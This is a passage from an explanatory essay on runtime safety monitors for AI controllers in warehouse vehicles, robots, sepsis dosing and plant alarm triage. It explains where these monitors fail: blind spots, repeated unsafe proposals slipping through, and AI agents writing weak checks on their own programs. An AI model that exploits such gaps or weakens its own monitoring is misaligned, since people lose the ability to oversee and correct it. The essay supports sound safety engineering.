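Because the model controls only speed and steering, the builder can also list its dangerous failure modes as movements of the vehicle, such as an unexpected start, without predicting which image or instruction will cause them.

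A stronger monitor could make even this evidence unnecessary for safety. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove that a limit on the risk can hold for any model, even if someone replaces the model while the system is running. The monitor must work out the complete set of safe moves from its own measurements, the model must be able to reach the motors only through the monitor, and a certified fallback must be available. Field history would then show only how often the vehicle stopped. The builder could retrain or replace the model without repeating the safety argument, which would remove most of the trouble with version control.

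The proof requires the monitor to determine which moves are safe without relying on the model's proposal. Suppose a monitor instead tests each proposal separately and wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe ones. If its errors are independent and the model keeps proposing unsafe moves, the chance that the monitor accepts at least one is 40% within 10 tries and 92% within 50. The warehouse limiter avoids this problem because it sets the maximum speed from the scanner's reading alone.

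### When the monitor misses what the model gets wrong

The limit of one miss in 100,000 is an average over all the model's unsafe moves. Suppose the scanner's beam sweeps at ankle height, below loads that stick out from the shelves. If one in 1,000 unsafe moves is towards such a load, there will be one dangerous event per 100,000 hours, which is 100 times the target, even if the scanner never misses anything else.

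Training can make this problem worse while making the system safer overall. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to place a cube in a tray. An unchanged open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged from camera images whether each attempt had succeeded. In a common failure, the arm held the cube above the tray floor without letting go.

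| Measure | Untrained robot | Trained robot |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts in which the cube was left hovering | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovering cubes that the monitor missed | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Missed hovering cubes, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

Training removed most of the obvious failures. In a larger share of the remaining failures, the cube was below the rim of the tray, and the rim hid the gap from the camera. In a separate test, the monitor missed 148 of 160 cubes below the rim and none of 160 above it.

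The warehouse builder should not estimate missed failures by multiplying a new model's failure rate by a miss rate measured with the old one. Here, that would have predicted misses in about 0.5% of attempts, when the actual figure was 0.9%. The exact figures are uncertain because the trained robot left only 175 cubes hovering, but the camera angle is a convincing explanation for the difference. The better model still reduced missed failures by more than four-fifths.

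A simple sensor makes such gaps easier to find in advance. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a laser-based obstacle detector for cars. The detector is guaranteed to detect an object at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the software. Engineers can calculate a safe maximum speed from this formula. Shorter objects need some other protection.

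Wan and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot be both reliable and useful if two situations give it identical inputs but require different decisions. Suppose a plastic curtain that the vehicle may push through gives the same scanner reading as a person. A monitor that lets the vehicle through the curtain 99% of the time will also let it drive into the person at least 99% of the time. The builder has to add another sensor or remove the curtain.

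### A safe way to stop

Bansal and colleagues also state that a simplex design assumes its fallback always has a safe action available, and that taking it leaves the system in a state where another safe action is available. The warehouse vehicle can usually just stop. But hard braking could tip a tall load, and a stopped vehicle could block a fire exit, so the builder has to check that stopping is safe everywhere the vehicle goes. A flying drone needs a different fallback, because it would fall if it switched off its motors.

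Frequent stops are a practical problem too. An earlier design by some of the same researchers could only bring a car to a full stop, which made it overcautious even when the AI had made no mistake. In the new design, the monitor reports which limit the AI's proposal broke, and the AI makes another proposal. The car stops only if the second proposal is also unsafe. Bansal and colleagues prove that this design is safe if the monitor never accepts an unsafe move. With a monitor that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe moves, the extra try could nearly double the risk.

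A builder should therefore measure a monitor's drawbacks as well as its benefits. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring how much safety the monitor adds, how much hazard remains, and how much useful operation it prevents. *LabGuard* (2026) has an encouraging result on the last measure. It turns written laboratory rules into monitors for simulated robots, and these monitors intervened at a rate of no more than 0.5% on any task without making the robots less successful. The evidence on safety is weaker, because only a pouring experiment had an independent check of the outcomes. In the other experiments, the safety system itself logged the violations.

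### Tasks without a simple check

The design works for the vehicle because a distance reading shows whether a move is dangerous. Many tasks people want language models to do have no such reading. Habli and colleagues point out that even an image classifier is hard to check while it runs, because the system has no correct answer to compare its output with.

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. AI agents wrote programs for five kinds of task, along with checks meant to detect when the programs' assumptions no longer held. The researchers then changed the conditions so that many of the programs failed.

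The checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed between 52% and 89% of the failures in four of the five tasks. In three of those four, a simple rule raised an alarm when a program's successes fell below half their normal number, and it missed only 7% to 9% of the failures. The fourth task was compiling a daily report from several apps, and the program could not observe whether its report was correct. A general monitor that looked for departures from normal operation missed 61% of the failures in that task.

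Codex wrote much better checks after Cao and colleagues explained that these checks were the only way to call it back. The new checks caught every failure in the report task, so monitoring can work even when the outcome is unobservable. But checks written by three open-weight models still missed 84% to 100% of failures after the same explanation, so a builder should not let an open-weight model write its own monitor.

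A simple rule may cover little in medical treatment. Habli and colleagues describe an AI system that recommended doses of a drug to raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggested sudden large dose changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. After the researchers modified and retrained it, the figure fell to 8%.

A dose limiter could easily block every sudden change, including those that clinicians sometimes make, but it could not detect whether a gradual change was right for the patient. Keeping the old dose is not a safe fallback if the patient is getting worse. General medical advice is even harder to safeguard. If someone asks a model whether chest pain can wait until morning, no sensor can detect that "yes" is a dangerous answer.

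Alarm triage has the same difficulty. Suppose a model at a chemical plant decides which alarms an operator should see first. If it ranks an important alarm last, the output looks the same as if it were correctly ranking an unimportant one last. The obvious fallback, showing every alarm, could overload the operator.

The operator is also a weak monitor. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action once in 10 demands, or once in 100 at best. If the model hid an important alarm once every 100 hours and the operator caught nine out of ten of these, one would go unnoticed every 1,000 hours, a rate 10,000 times the warehouse vehicle's target.

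A plant could still use the model to sort its other alarms if the model had no way to hide or delay the safety-related ones. Under HSE's guidance, safety-related alarms should be independent of the process control system, have the highest priority and stay on view at all times.

Learned monitors might eventually help where simple rules do not. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector that reads the internal signals of a robot's vision-language model and works on tasks it was not trained on. Open weights help because they give the builder access to those signals. But the detector is itself learned and depends on the network it is supposed to check. It could reduce failures, but it would need its own safety evidence before it could take over the safety function.

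### When people come to rely on the model

A common objection to this approach is that people will treat the uncertified part as safe anyway. After a year without an accident, workers may stop watching the vehicle and walk closer to it, and a manager may raise its speed. Habli and colleagues list over-reliance among the problems a safety case has to address.

HSE's guidance partly answers this question. A control system is safety-related, whatever the company calls it, if the company claims fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours to show that the risk is tolerable. To claim a rate below that limit for the model, the company would need the evidence that the builder was trying to avoid. The warehouse calculation assumes a rate 1,000 times higher than the limit, so it allows for a model that behaves badly.

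This limits what a company can formally claim, but it doesn't stop workers from trusting the vehicle. The builder can prepare for that by assuming in the risk assessment that nobody will step aside, and showing that the scanner and brakes are still sufficient. It should also repeat the assessment if the log shows the scanner intervening more often.

Safety can also depend on the model in a less obvious way, because of the vehicle's route. The scanner can't detect people around a blind corner, and if someone steps out 1 metre ahead of a vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second, the brakes can't stop it in time. If the vehicle is safe there only because the model has learned to slow down at corners, the model is performing a safety function. The builder can move that function to the certified limiter, for example by putting markers on the floor that trigger a lower speed limit before every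 blind corner.
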